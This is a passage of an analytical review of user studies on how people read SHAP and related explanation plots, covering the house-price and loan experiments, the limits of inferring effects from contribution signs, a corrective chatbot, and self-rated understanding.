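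The researchers suggest that seeing a bar chart or waterfall plot first may have helped people understand the force plot. Practice with the questions is another possible explanation. The experiment cannot separate the two because everyone who saw a force plot second had seen one of the other plots first. Separating them would have required a group that saw two force plots in a row. The distinction matters for a bank or hospital because staff who use the same plot every day get plenty of practice with it but may never see another kind.

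### Questions with faults

Questions 6 and 8 had especially low scores, and the wording explains much of it.

Question 6 asks what happens to the predicted price if a feature increases. The correct answer is "You cannot tell", but 91 percent of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, for example that more crime must make a house cheaper. This mistake is important, but it differs from misreading the sign of a contribution. A participant could correctly see that the crime rate had lowered this price and still be marked wrong for saying that more crime would lower it further.

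In their discussion, Collaris and colleagues describe questions 5 and 6 as both asking what happens if a feature increases, but in the printed questionnaire only question 6 does. Question 5 asks which features would increase the price if the model did not consider them, and the natural answer is the features with negative contributions. Strictly speaking, readers cannot answer this from the plot either, and question 5 had no "cannot tell" option. In the fever-and-cough model, for example, the patient with a fever and no cough has a predicted risk of 0. Ignoring the fever would leave the prediction at 0, because that is the average for someone known only to have no cough, even though the fever's contribution of +10 suggests the risk would drop.

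In question 8, participants had to give a "minimal set" of features that would put the price above a given sum. Collaris and colleagues required the set to be minimal so that there would be only one right answer, but many participants seem to have overlooked this condition. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found that 52 percent would have been right without it.

Another problem with question 8 is its reference to features that would put the price above the sum "if considered by the model". Additivity guarantees that the baseline and all the contributions add up to the prediction, but not that the baseline and some of the contributions add up to what the model would predict from those features alone. For the patient with both symptoms, the baseline of 20 and fever's 30 points make 50, but the average prediction for patients known only to have a fever is 40. If the question were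 which symptom would put the risk above 45, a reader who added up the bars would choose fever, while one who knew the model would say that fever alone is not enough.

These faults lower the category scores. The sign score averages four questions, so if it is about 44 percent and at most 9 percent of participants got question 6 right, the other three must average around 56 percent. That is still well below the basic questions, but the 44 percent isn't the share of people who can tell a positive contribution from a negative one. The additivity score averages three questions, so accepting the answers of the 52 percent on question 8 would raise it by up to 17 points, depending on how many participants had already satisfied the original wording.

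The comparison between the plots is more reliable, because everyone answered the same nine questions, and when Collaris and colleagues repeated the analysis without questions 6 and 8, the main results hardly changed. The comparison between the question categories is weaker, even without those two questions. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but treats all the questions within a category as equally hard. With so few questions in each category, the results show only that these sign questions were harder than these ranking questions, not that sign questions are harder in general.

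Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation, one of them made with SHAP. Participants generally read the displayed information correctly but made mistakes when they looked for information that wasn't there. This fits the idea that question 6 measured something different from the other questions in its category.

### Redrawn plots

Some of SHAP's design choices look odd, and Collaris and colleagues wondered whether they had made the plots harder to read. For the second experiment, they flipped the waterfall plot to read downwards from the baseline to the prediction, and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where the other plots have them. They left the bar chart unchanged and asked 279 new participants the same questions.

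The new designs made no notable difference. When the researchers analyzed both experiments together, they found somewhat lower scores in the second, mostly on the basic questions, with a coefficient of −0.46. The bar chart is the reference category in their model, so this coefficient describes people who answered basic questions with a bar chart. It corresponds to a drop from about 87 to about 81 percent. Since the bar chart's design hadn't changed, the most likely explanation is that the second group of participants was a little weaker or less careful than the first. Two groups recruited in almost the same way can evidently differ by about as much as some of the effects under study.

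The force plot's deficit on the basic questions also shrank in the second experiment, by about two thirds, although the change was not statistically significant. The gap narrowed because the bar-chart readers did worse. The estimated score with the force plot stayed at about 77 percent, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the new design helped. The paper's conclusion calls the force plot "consistently worse", which is stronger than the second experiment supports.

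A fair test of the new designs would have randomly assigned people to the old or new version within one experiment. Without such a test, the evidence rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

### Cognitive skill and knowledge of AI

Collaris and colleagues expected people with more skill or experience to benefit more from the complex plots. Before the test, participants rated their familiarity with charts, their knowledge of AI, and what the paper calls their cognitive skills. These differences mattered very little. In the first experiment, neither familiarity with charts nor knowledge of AI significantly affected the number of correct answers with any of the plots.

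In the two experiments combined, people who reported more knowledge of AI scored slightly worse. Each additional unit on the knowledge scale was associated with a total score about two percentage points lower, which is less than half a question in 18. People who reported more knowledge also found the plots more informative, and finding them informative was itself associated with slightly better scores, but not by enough to offset the difference. The effect is too small to matter in practice, and the study did not test any explanation for it. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people who say they know about AI will read these plots better. The scale ran from no knowledge to "demonstrated expertise", but participants rated themselves, and such self-ratings have their own problems.

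The results for cognitive skill were inconsistent. With a bar chart, people with high scores did better on additivity questions than people with low scores, by roughly seven percentage points. The advantage was weaker with the force plot and seemed to reverse with the waterfall plot. If anything, this is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, since high scorers gained least from the plot with the most information. But the scale's name is misleading, because it measures whether people enjoy thinking hard, not how well they do it. It asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". The experiments did not include a test of reasoning or chart reading.

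The paper concludes that its recommendations apply to all users, whatever their visual literacy, cognitive skill or experience with AI. This goes too far, because all the participants had a degree. A lack of significant differences among graduates doesn't show that a borrower who left school at 16 would read the plots equally well.

### The same plots for loan decisions

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* also compares plots, using 438 participants and a model that recommends whether to approve a loan. Each person saw only one kind of display, so they couldn't learn from a second, but everyone took a short tutorial with a model that predicts whether to wear a coat. They then looked at seven loan scenarios and answered questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. Across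 the whole project, about three quarters of participants said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the average comprehension score was 41.2 with LIME's bar chart, 39.7 with SHAP's waterfall plot and 38.7 with SHAP's force plot. LIME normally calculates its numbers differently, but the study used the same contributions for every display, so the comparison is between the drawings. The order matches the main pattern in the house-price study, with the force plot last and the waterfall plot close to the bar chart, but the differences are small. The type of display had a significant effect overall, but most of the variation came from two displays that don't print contributions, which scored 23 and 24.

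The gap between the bar chart and the force plot may be smaller here because the loan model used only five features, which leaves more room for labels. The tutorial may also have helped. The bar chart's small lead may come from other parts of LIME's display, which also includes a separate chart of the model's probabilities and a table of the applicant's details.

About two thirds of the bar chart's 41.2 points came from the question about which factors pushed towards yes or no, because each scenario had several factors to mark. The total therefore mostly measures whether people could tell positive contributions from negative ones. No question required people to add contributions, so the study did not test the waterfall plot's supposed strength.

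In their comments, very few participants found the baseline useful, though many probably did not need it for these questions. Some also found it counterintuitive that SHAP shows positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue, a choice that Collaris and colleagues also criticise.

### Readers with mathematical training

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values* (Moreira Cunha and Barbosa, 2024), tested people who should have had an easier time because they had a background in mathematics or statistics and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning. The fullest account is Cunha's master's thesis, *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reports results for 11 people.

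The model predicted whether a patient had diabetes. Participants read that the patients were extraterrestrials with an unknown disease, and the features were called "Symptom 1", "Symptom 2" and so on, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Participants first studied four cases, with the true diagnosis and the model's prediction for each, and then classified four new cases without help. Next they studied and classified cases with a SHAP plot, and finally cases with both a plot and a written description of it. Each person saw only one type of plot: a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a beeswarm plot, which shows the contributions for many cases as clouds of dots.

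Participants classified 50 percent of the cases correctly without an explanation, 59 percent with a plot, and 9 percent with a plot and text. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent. The improvement with a plot was far from statistically significant, but there were so few participants that only a very large effect would have been significant.

Nobody correctly classified either of the two new cases in the last round, and Cunha suspects that they were too hard. That can't fully explain the collapse in accuracy, because participants got one of the repeated cases right half the time overall but never in the last round. Fatigue or confusing text may also have contributed.

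Some participants were also unsure whether to give the true diagnosis or the model's prediction. By design, the model was wrong on two of the four cases in each set, so anyone who answered the wrong question would have lost half the marks, even with perfect answers to it.

The comparison between the plots is based on even less evidence. Participants classified 41 percent of cases correctly with bar charts, 38 percent with beeswarm plots and 25 percent with waterfall plots, and those who used waterfall plots were the most confident overall. But the percentages imply that only three or four people used each type of plot, and the difference between the bar chart and the waterfall plot is five answers out of 32.

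Moreira Cunha and Barbosa conclude that the plots can confuse even people with mathematical training. Participants' comments support this, and one participant said the plot had made no sense without the text. The scores are weaker evidence, because classifying a new case takes more than reading a plot. Cunha thought, from the written answers, that some participants with advanced knowledge had understood the plots and still got most of the cases wrong.

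## Conclusions people draw that the explanation does not support

Someone can read every bar in a Shapley plot correctly and still draw a conclusion that the plot doesn't support. The most tempting conclusions are about how the prediction would change if a feature changed. For example, a bar showing that a person's age raised their score doesn't show that being older would raise it further. In the house-price study, 91 percent of participants expected the price to go up or down if a feature increased, although the plot could not show which.

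### Why the sign does not give the direction of change

Suppose a model scores people on age alone. A third are 25 and score 40, a third are 45 and score 70, and a third are 65 and score 40, so the baseline, which is the average score, is 50.

| Age | Score | Contribution of age | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −10 | Being older |
| 45 | 70 | +20 | Neither |
| 65 | 40 | −10 | Being younger |

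The 45-year-old has a contribution of +20, yet growing older would lower the score. The 25-year-old and the 65-year-old have identical bars, but the 25-year-old would score higher if older and the 65-year-old if younger, so no rule based only on the bars could give both of them correct advice.

A contribution compares a person's score with the average over everybody, including very different people, while the effect of a small change depends only on how the model scores people who are nearly the same. A second model could agree with the first on everyone between 40 and 50 but give a score of 100 to people of 25 and 65. The baseline would then be 90, and the 45-year-old's contribution would be −20 instead of +20, yet growing a year older would have the same effect under both models. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a rival method, attributes this problem to the way SHAP fills in unknown features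 with values from the whole dataset.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem covers SHAP and any other method that has additivity and treats features separately when the model does. It assumes a type of model flexible enough for scores to bend as a feature changes, as most neural networks are. For any contribution of a feature and any pattern of scores near the person in question, some model of that type has both.

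It follows that no way of reading the contribution is safe. Suppose a reader has a rule for judging from a contribution whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. Let $a$ be the rule's chance of being right about the rising model that it handles worst, and $b$ its chance of being right about the falling model that it handles worst. Then

$$a+b\le 1$$

No rule for inferring from Shapley values whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases can guarantee better combined accuracy on the two cases than a coin toss, which is right half the time on each. A rule that identifies every model whose output rises must be wrong about some model whose output falls.

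This is a worst case, and SHAP might do better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For a sample of cases, they worked out whether raising a feature slightly would give a higher output than lowering it, and checked whether the SHAP contribution predicted the answer. In almost all the tests, it did little better than guessing. On some of the simpler datasets, measuring the model's slope at that case's feature values did much better.

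Linear models are an exception if the reader also knows whether the feature's value is above or below average, because the reader can then work out the direction of the feature's effect from the sign of its contribution. The sign alone isn't enough. In the earlier example of house prices, the six-room house had a positive contribution and the three-room house a negative one, but an extra room would raise the price of either. SHAP's plots usually print the person's own value beside each bar, but not the average. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues used only the contribution, as a reader who goes by the colour of the bars would, so they don't show that someone who also knew the averages would do as badly.

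Specialists make the same mistake. Sarpong and Commey list statements from published applied papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its contribution. By that reasoning, turning 46 would raise the 45-year-old's prediction by 20 points.

### Statements that nobody can judge from the explanation

A test that asks only questions the explanation can answer will miss unsupported conclusions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 200 people in Britain to judge two statements about each explanation, which gave enough information to judge only one of them. Participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Nearly four in five said they had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms.

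The explanations concerned models that predict whether a person has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. There were four kinds:

- a bar chart of feature importance;
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary;
- a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would reverse the prediction;
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

The researchers presented each explanation as coming from a different model for a different disease, to stop participants from combining explanations and working out how a single model behaved.

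The feature-importance chart, which was not a SHAP plot, showed how much each feature mattered to the model as a whole. It came from transparent models, meaning models simple enough for a person to inspect. The researchers chose such models so that they could attribute mistakes to the reader rather than to an inaccurate explanation. The bars had no sign, so readers could not be misled by one. The chart showed that the model used all seven features and that glucose was the most important. It did not show whether a higher body-mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk, because it showed how much these features mattered but not in which direction.

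Participants were right 68 percent of the time about the statement that the explanation settled. For the statement it left open, the paper's regression coefficients imply that they were right about 20 percent of the time, below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers. People who wrongly judged the open statement true or false were also more confident than people who saw that they couldn't tell.

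The paper's title comes from its main conclusion, that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The evidence for this is thin. It rests on four kinds of explanation, and only the counterfactual explanation has a clearly higher score for open statements. The same coefficients put its score at about 39 percent, compared with 20 percent for the bar chart, 24 percent for the map and 27 percent for the model itself. The model was the hardest of the four to read, but people over-interpreted it nearly as often as the bar chart. There is firmer evidence that participants who did well on the settled statements did no better than others on the open ones.

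Some participants might have chosen "cannot infer" whenever they were unsure, which would make their correct answers weak evidence of understanding. The researchers found that participants chose it an average of 1.875 times in eight statements, too rarely for it to have been their habitual answer when unsure. But this average doesn't show that they chose it for the right statements. By the same rough calculation, they chose it for about 28 percent of the statements where it was right and 19 percent of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished between the two.

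### Nine interviews about a credit limit

In the *Explanation Navigator* study, Xuan and colleagues used the same kind of test with SHAP. They first interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card. Each interview lasted over an hour and concerned an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had used six features, such as the share of payments made on time, to give Alex a score of 31 out of 100, and approval required 50.

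Participants saw a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one after another. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how one person's prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. While participants looked at each display, the researchers asked which features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature had contributed positively or negatively, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. A reader can answer only the first two questions from the SHAP chart, but can answer the last two from the ICE curves.

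People generally read the bars correctly, but four of the nine also used a contribution's sign and size to predict what would happen if the feature increased, and three used the contributions to decide what Alex should do. One participant reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low" and needed to go up. This happens to be good advice for somebody who pays late. But if using too much of the available credit had lowered Alex's score, the same reasoning would have led Alex to use more.

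The researchers tried two ways of supplying the missing information. They first showed all three explanations on the screen together, so that the answer to every question was available. Participants tended to rely on one display and interpret the others to fit it. One ranked the features using the ICE curves, which don't give a ranking, and treated the SHAP chart as confirmation. Another gave up on the SHAP chart because they couldn't see what its increases and decreases were for.

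Participants then asked questions of a chatbot that replied with a suitable explanation, but this didn't reliably help either. Someone who already believed that one chart answered a question had no reason to change their mind when they saw a second chart that also answered it.

Xuan and colleagues relate this to research on correcting misconceptions. Readers given only the correct information often keep the old belief alongside it. Correction works better when a text states the mistake, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. They built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, on this principle. It runs on GPT-5.1 and draws on a written description of what each explanation is for, how software produces it and what it cannot show. If someone looking at a SHAP chart asks whether paying on time would raise the score, the chatbot first says that the chart explains the current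 score and does not predict the effect of changes. It then brings up the ICE curve, which does predict that effect.

### Three groups and ten questions

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited people online and kept 316 after attention checks. Of these, 158 saw ICE curves and 158 saw SHAP bar charts. About 71 percent of all participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI.

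Participants who saw SHAP charts were in three groups. One had only the chart and a short note on what it shows. A second could also question a chatbot that explained when and why the chart couldn't be used to answer a question, but offered no alternative. The third had the full Explanation Navigator. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and the two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. All three groups then took the same test on two new applicants, without the chatbot.

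The test had five questions per applicant, ten in all, and "cannot tell from this explanation" was always among the answers. Four of the ten were within scope:

- Which two factors had the biggest impact on this score?
- Did the current value of a given feature contribute positively or negatively?

The other six were out of scope:

- If a given feature increased and the rest stayed the same, would the score be higher or lower?
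- What could this applicant change to get a score of 50?
- Is a given feature the most important one for all applicants?

These are the results for SHAP, with a last row for an imaginary participant who gives the same answer every time:

| | Participants | Within-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 54 | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 53 | 79.2% | 49.7% |
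| Chatbot that states the limits and supplies a fitting explanation | 51 | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Someone who always answers "cannot tell" | – | 0% | 100% |

With the chart alone, people recognised fewer than two of the six out-of-scope questions. Picking answers at random would have given about the same score, 28 percent, because two of the three question types offered four answers and the other offered three. These people weren't guessing, since they did much better on the within-scope questions than guessing would have allowed. But they had no particular tendency to notice when the chart lacked the answer, even though the instructions asked them to judge whether it gave enough information.

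The 28.7 percent covers several kinds of mistake. Generalising from one case to the whole model, as in the question about all applicants, is a different error from inferring a direction from a sign. Xuan and colleagues report a single score for all six questions, so readers can't tell from it which mistake was most common.

The last row of the table shows why a single total would be misleading. Somebody who answered "cannot tell" ten times would get 60 percent without looking at the chart. The people who had only the chart averaged about 44 percent, if one weights their two scores by the number of questions, so by that measure they understood less than someone who understood nothing. (The paper gives overall scores of 49.3 percent for the chart alone and 76.0 percent for the full chatbot. Neither matches the separate scores, which imply 44.3 and 71.6.)

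### Understanding or a habit of saying "cannot tell"

The full chatbot raised accuracy on questions outside the chart's scope by 37 percentage points. People may have understood the chart's limits better, or getting half an hour's worth of warnings in a few minutes may have made them wary of every question.

The within-scope scores rule out the simplest version of that suspicion. Suppose the chatbot had no effect except to make people say "cannot tell" to a share $h$ of all questions, whatever the question was, and that they otherwise answered as the chart-only group did. To reach the observed out-of-scope score, $h$ would have to satisfy

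$$h+(1-h)\times 0.287=0.657$$

which gives $h$ = 0.52. Within-scope accuracy would then have fallen to 0.48 × 67.6, or about 32 percent. It rose to 80.4 percent instead. Whatever people learned, they applied it to some questions and not to others.

Participants may have learned when to answer "cannot tell" without learning why. The chatbot's introduction offered sample questions, several of which closely resembled the test questions. One was "Would improving this applicant's on-time payment rate increase their score?" Another asked whether the chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for applicants in general. A participant who tried these and read the replies could have started the test knowing to answer "cannot tell" to "would" questions but not to "did" questions. This knowledge is useful to a borrower and counts as shallow understanding, but it might fail if someone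 phrased a question differently.

A harder test would include unrehearsed out-of-scope questions, such as whether late payments cause people to default, and within-scope questions that begin with "would". It could also require participants to explain their answers. Someone who understands why the sign doesn't give the direction should be able to explain how the 25-year-old and the 65-year-old can have the same bar and need opposite advice. Participants in this study took the test straight after talking to the chatbot, so repeating it a week later would show whether the lesson lasts.

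The rise in within-scope accuracy, about half a question out of four, needs a separate explanation. The chatbot answered within-scope questions directly, so participants who asked them got practice in reading the chart. They also spent six or seven minutes in conversation, while the chart-only group had nothing comparable to do. A control group that spent the same time studying more charts would show how much of the gain comes from time and practice. Some people in the chart-only group may also have answered "cannot tell" when the chart did contain the answer, and the chatbot may have made this mistake less common among those who used it. Xuan and colleagues could check this by counting how often people gave each wrong answer.

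Practice is a poor explanation for the difference between the two chatbots. The groups talked for similar lengths of time, 6.4 and 7.4 minutes on average across both kinds of chart, and asked 11 or 12 questions each. Their within-scope scores were nearly the same, but the group that also received a fitting explanation scored 16 points higher on the out-of-scope questions. This is the best evidence in the study that the content of the chatbot's replies mattered. The paper's suggested reason is that the second explanation provides a contrast, so people who have seen a curve that shows what happens when payments improve can see that the SHAP chart shows something different.

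The experiment can't show whether both parts of the reply are necessary, because no group received a fitting explanation without a statement of the limits. Xuan and colleagues left out such a group because the explanation alone had already failed in the interviews. But the interviews had no comparison group, and the nine participants had spent much of the session defending their first impressions.

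In a check of 100 questions that participants had put to the full version of the chatbot, it chose the right tool 83 times. Some people may therefore have received an unsuitable explanation, and a more reliable chatbot might have produced a larger benefit. People who had just had the full treatment still missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions. Those told only about the limits also rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than the chart-only group did, so a bank that adds such warnings should expect some customers to like its explanations less.

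### Whether common sense counts as a mistake

Marking these answers wrong may seem harsh. An applicant who has missed payments knows that lenders dislike it, so it is sensible to conclude that a better record would raise the score. That is probably true of the model too, since it learned from the histories of real borrowers. People reading any chart combine what it shows with what they already know, and this is not usually considered a misreading.

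Some of the figures, including the 91 percent in the house-price study, don't necessarily show that people misread the plot, since many of those participants may have read it correctly and added a fair guess about Boston. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only what a reader can learn from the contribution alone. Someone who ignores the chart and relies on experience may predict a model's behaviour rather well if the model is simple and follows the usual patterns.

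The reply works less well for the four interviewees who used the bars to decide which way a feature should change. The participant who wanted to raise every feature with a negative contribution was following a rule about the chart that goes against common sense for a feature such as the share of credit used. One question in the online test was also about what would happen if Alex had more loans. Experience gives no clear answer, since a long list of past loans could be a sign of reliability or of trouble. In the interviews, one participant noticed that Alex's number of loans was at the peak of its ICE curve, so either more or fewer loans would have lowered the score, as with the 45-year-old's age.

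People consult an explanation partly to find out whether the model behaves differently from what they would expect. Someone who fills gaps in the explanation with common sense, but believes the answer came from the chart, will conclude that the model behaves as they expected. They are then unlikely to notice if it does something odd, such as penalising a small capital gain more than none at all.

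The published scores record only whether an answer was right, so they can't show whether people relied on common sense or misread the chart. The wrong answers themselves would be more informative, because people who rely on common sense should expect more punctual payment to raise the score whether its bar is positive or negative, while people who misread the chart should give different answers depending on the bar's sign. Researchers could also give the features meaningless names, as Cunha did, so that experience wouldn't help.

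For ordinary use, it would be fairer to ask borrowers both what they think would happen and whether the chart shows it. A borrower who answers "the score would go up, but I know that from dealing with banks" deserves full marks. One who answers "it would go up, because the bar is negative" has drawn a conclusion the chart does not support, even if the score would go up.

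## Predicting the model, and the feeling of having understood it

Someone who reads a Shapley plot correctly and draws no unsupported conclusions from it may still have little idea what the model will do with a new case. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which they describe a new case and ask people to predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see a case with its prediction and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the case were different.

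Many studies also ask people how well they think they have understood. These ratings take seconds to collect, while a prediction task needs a working model, carefully chosen cases and much more of each participant's time. Collecting both shows whether the ratings match the test results well enough to replace the tests, and identifies people who feel sure but are wrong. In a bank or a hospital, these people are the least likely to ask a colleague for help.

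### A loan table shaded by contributions

The standard example with Shapley explanations is *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021). Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history, gender and number of dependants. The baseline was 32 percent.

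The researchers avoided SHAP's own plots because even specialists had struggled with them in earlier work. They built a spreadsheet-like table of 16 loan requests, one per row. Red and blue had the same meaning as in SHAP's plots, and stronger colours meant larger contributions. Pointing at a cell brought up the number. Having three or more dependants, for example, had lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the table, load another 16 requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

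Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call under a researcher's supervision. Another 107 people, recruited on Prolific, worked alone. About 73 percent of the supervised group and 64 percent of the crowd workers said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The session had five stages:

1. The crowd workers spent five minutes with a table of predictions that showed no contributions. The supervised group skipped this stage.
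2. Everyone explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions.
4. They answered eight prediction questions about borrowers whose contributions they could not see.
5. They saw their answers next to the model's, with the contributions for each borrower and a line telling them how many of the eight they had got right.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers explained three of the levels in advance. Level 1 meant knowing which features the model used and what it predicted. Level 4 meant knowing the features' relative importance, and level 7 meant knowing how much each value mattered and how the features interacted.

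### Three right answers out of eight

In six of the eight questions, participants placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, from 0–20 percent to 81–100 percent. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or the safest of three borrowers. Someone who guessed every time would get

$$6\times\tfrac{1}{5}+2\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.87$$

questions right on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. That is 36 and 33 percent, compared with 23 percent for guessing. Both groups did significantly better than chance, but only by about one question.

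Counting correct answers treats a near miss the same as an answer that is far off, so Chromik and colleagues also measured how many ranges each answer was from the correct one. The supervised group was off by 1.07 ranges on average and the crowd workers by 1.22. Random answers would be off by 1.7, and always choosing the range containing the baseline would be off by 1.5. Both groups did better than either, so they had evidently learned something about the model.

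The study doesn't show that they learned it from the contributions, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The crowd workers rated their understanding after the first stage, but the researchers didn't test it then. Common sense about credit records could also have helped. One participant soon noticed that credit history and the prediction went together, which is visible in the table without any shading.

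### How the self-ratings changed

| When people rated their understanding | Supervised group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without contributions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The crowd workers' ratings rose significantly when they got the shaded table. Writing an explanation then lowered the supervised group's average by 0.65, and 19 of its 40 participants lowered their ratings by at least one level. The crowd workers' average fell by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Answering the prediction questions didn't significantly lower the ratings in either group, and the supervised group's average rose slightly.

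Both groups' ratings fell significantly after they saw their results. The crowd workers' average dropped by one level, and 72 of the 107 lowered their rating. The supervised group's ratings had less room to fall because they had already dropped after the writing stage.

Chromik and colleagues think the supervised group noticed the gaps in their knowledge earlier because they tried harder. The supervised participants spent about 10 minutes exploring the table and 11 minutes writing, compared with about 4 and 7 minutes for the crowd workers. Someone who quickly writes a vague explanation may never get far enough to notice what they can't explain.

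### An illusion of depth or a poor mark

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil called this kind of overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". People think they understand how everyday devices and natural phenomena work, then rate their understanding lower once they have to explain them. Chromik and colleagues conclude that Shapley explanations can cause the same illusion. These explanations reduce a model's complicated behaviour to one number per feature, so a reader who knows the features and has seen some of their effects may feel that they know how the whole model works.

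The supervised group's drop after the writing stage fits this account well, because nobody had yet told them how they were doing. But the drop may have had little to do with the model. Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so perhaps any difficult writing task would have made these people more modest. A comparison group that wrote about how a bicycle works and then rated their understanding of the loan model would have tested this.

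The drop in ratings after participants saw their results is weaker evidence of an illusion. Someone who learns they got three out of eight has good reason to lower their rating, even if the original rating was sensible. Participants saw how many answers they got right, but the paper doesn't mention telling them that guessing would have produced about two. Crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even when they got five right, which is far better than chance.

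The ratings also don't match the test very well. A person at level 4 claims to know only which features matter more than others. Participants had to estimate a borrower's risk to within a range of 20 points, which takes understanding closer to level 7. Someone could choose level 4 and get three questions right without having overrated themselves. The average ratings just before the results were 4.10 and 4.63, so the typical participant wasn't claiming to have mastered the model.

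Still, people who lower their ratings after seeing their score probably expected a better one. Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction. The crowd workers were more confident on average than the supervised group, although their predictions were less accurate, which also suggests that they overestimated their performance. Asking people how many questions they thought they had got right, before showing them the results, would have been a more direct check.

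Even if the crowd workers were overconfident, SHAP was not the main cause. They rated themselves at 4.33 on average before they saw any SHAP contributions, and that average rose by only 0.42 after they saw the shaded table. Some of the increase may have come from the extra time or from experimenting with invented borrowers. By the end, their average had fallen below its starting point.

### Whether explanations of single cases can teach the model

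Low scores might also mean that the task doesn't suit the explanation. Each contribution applies to only one prediction, so a person could understand every cell in the loan table and still not know what the model would do with a new borrower.

Five of the loan model's features had two possible values, one had three and one had four. That makes 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 possible borrowers, of whom a screen of 16 shows at most 4 percent. The features interacted, so the contribution of a given value varied from row to row. If they hadn't interacted, and SHAP had treated them as independent, each value would have had the same contribution in every row, and a reader could have learned 17 numbers and added the right seven to the baseline.

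Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they explored the table, and all of them noticed that features interacted. They looked for cells with unusual colours, compared pairs of borrowers, and changed one feature at a time in an invented borrower. They found it hard to tell whether an exception was part of a wider pattern. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that another feature also contributed. Others assumed that having more dependants would always change the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when this turned out to be false.

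An experiment in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) distinguishes reading contributions from learning about the model. The 335 participants predicted which of two answers a model would give for cases with five features. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases with feedback and then took a test. People who had practised with signed contributions saw them for only half of the test cases. A comparison group never saw an explanation. The explanations used SHAP for the forest data, where the model predicted the type of tree cover from features such as elevation, and LIME for the other two datasets.

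| Data | Method | Correct with contributions visible | Correct with contributions hidden | Correct in the group that never saw any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | SHAP | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Income | LIME | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Wine quality | LIME | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |

With SHAP, the advantage disappeared completely when the contributions were no longer shown. In interviews for the same project, people said they compared the bars on each side and chose the side with more. Because SHAP values are additive, this usually gives the model's answer, even to someone who knows nothing else about the model. The 94.7 percent therefore measures how well people read the chart, and the 56.6 percent measures what they learned about the model.

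Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend that people trained with explanations did significantly better once the explanations were removed than people who had never seen any. Their published tests don't support this for signed contributions, where the difference was not significant in any of the three datasets. But the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, since its group assignment implies that only about 16 people per dataset never saw an explanation. Participants also had only 20 practice cases, while a loan officer might see thousands.

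Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) avoided the mismatch in *Rules or Weights?* by explaining the whole model instead of single cases, on the grounds that people tend to apply the same rules everywhere. The 340 participants were worse at changing a feature to get a different prediction (counterfactual simulation) than at forward simulation. A borrower who wants to know how to get a loan faces the counterfactual task.

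People can predict a model's outputs well without being able to explain the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign them to. A coloured band, similar to a feature explanation but not made with SHAP, was meant to mark the part of the curve that determined the class. A peak in that part meant one class and a valley meant the other. People whose bands were always in the right place averaged 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 scored at least 80 percent, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong rule and two said they had found no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

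Forward simulation is a reasonable test for someone who will have to predict the model's output without an explanation, such as an adviser who tells customers whether it is worth applying, but it is a poor test of a chart that a borrower sees once, about their own application.

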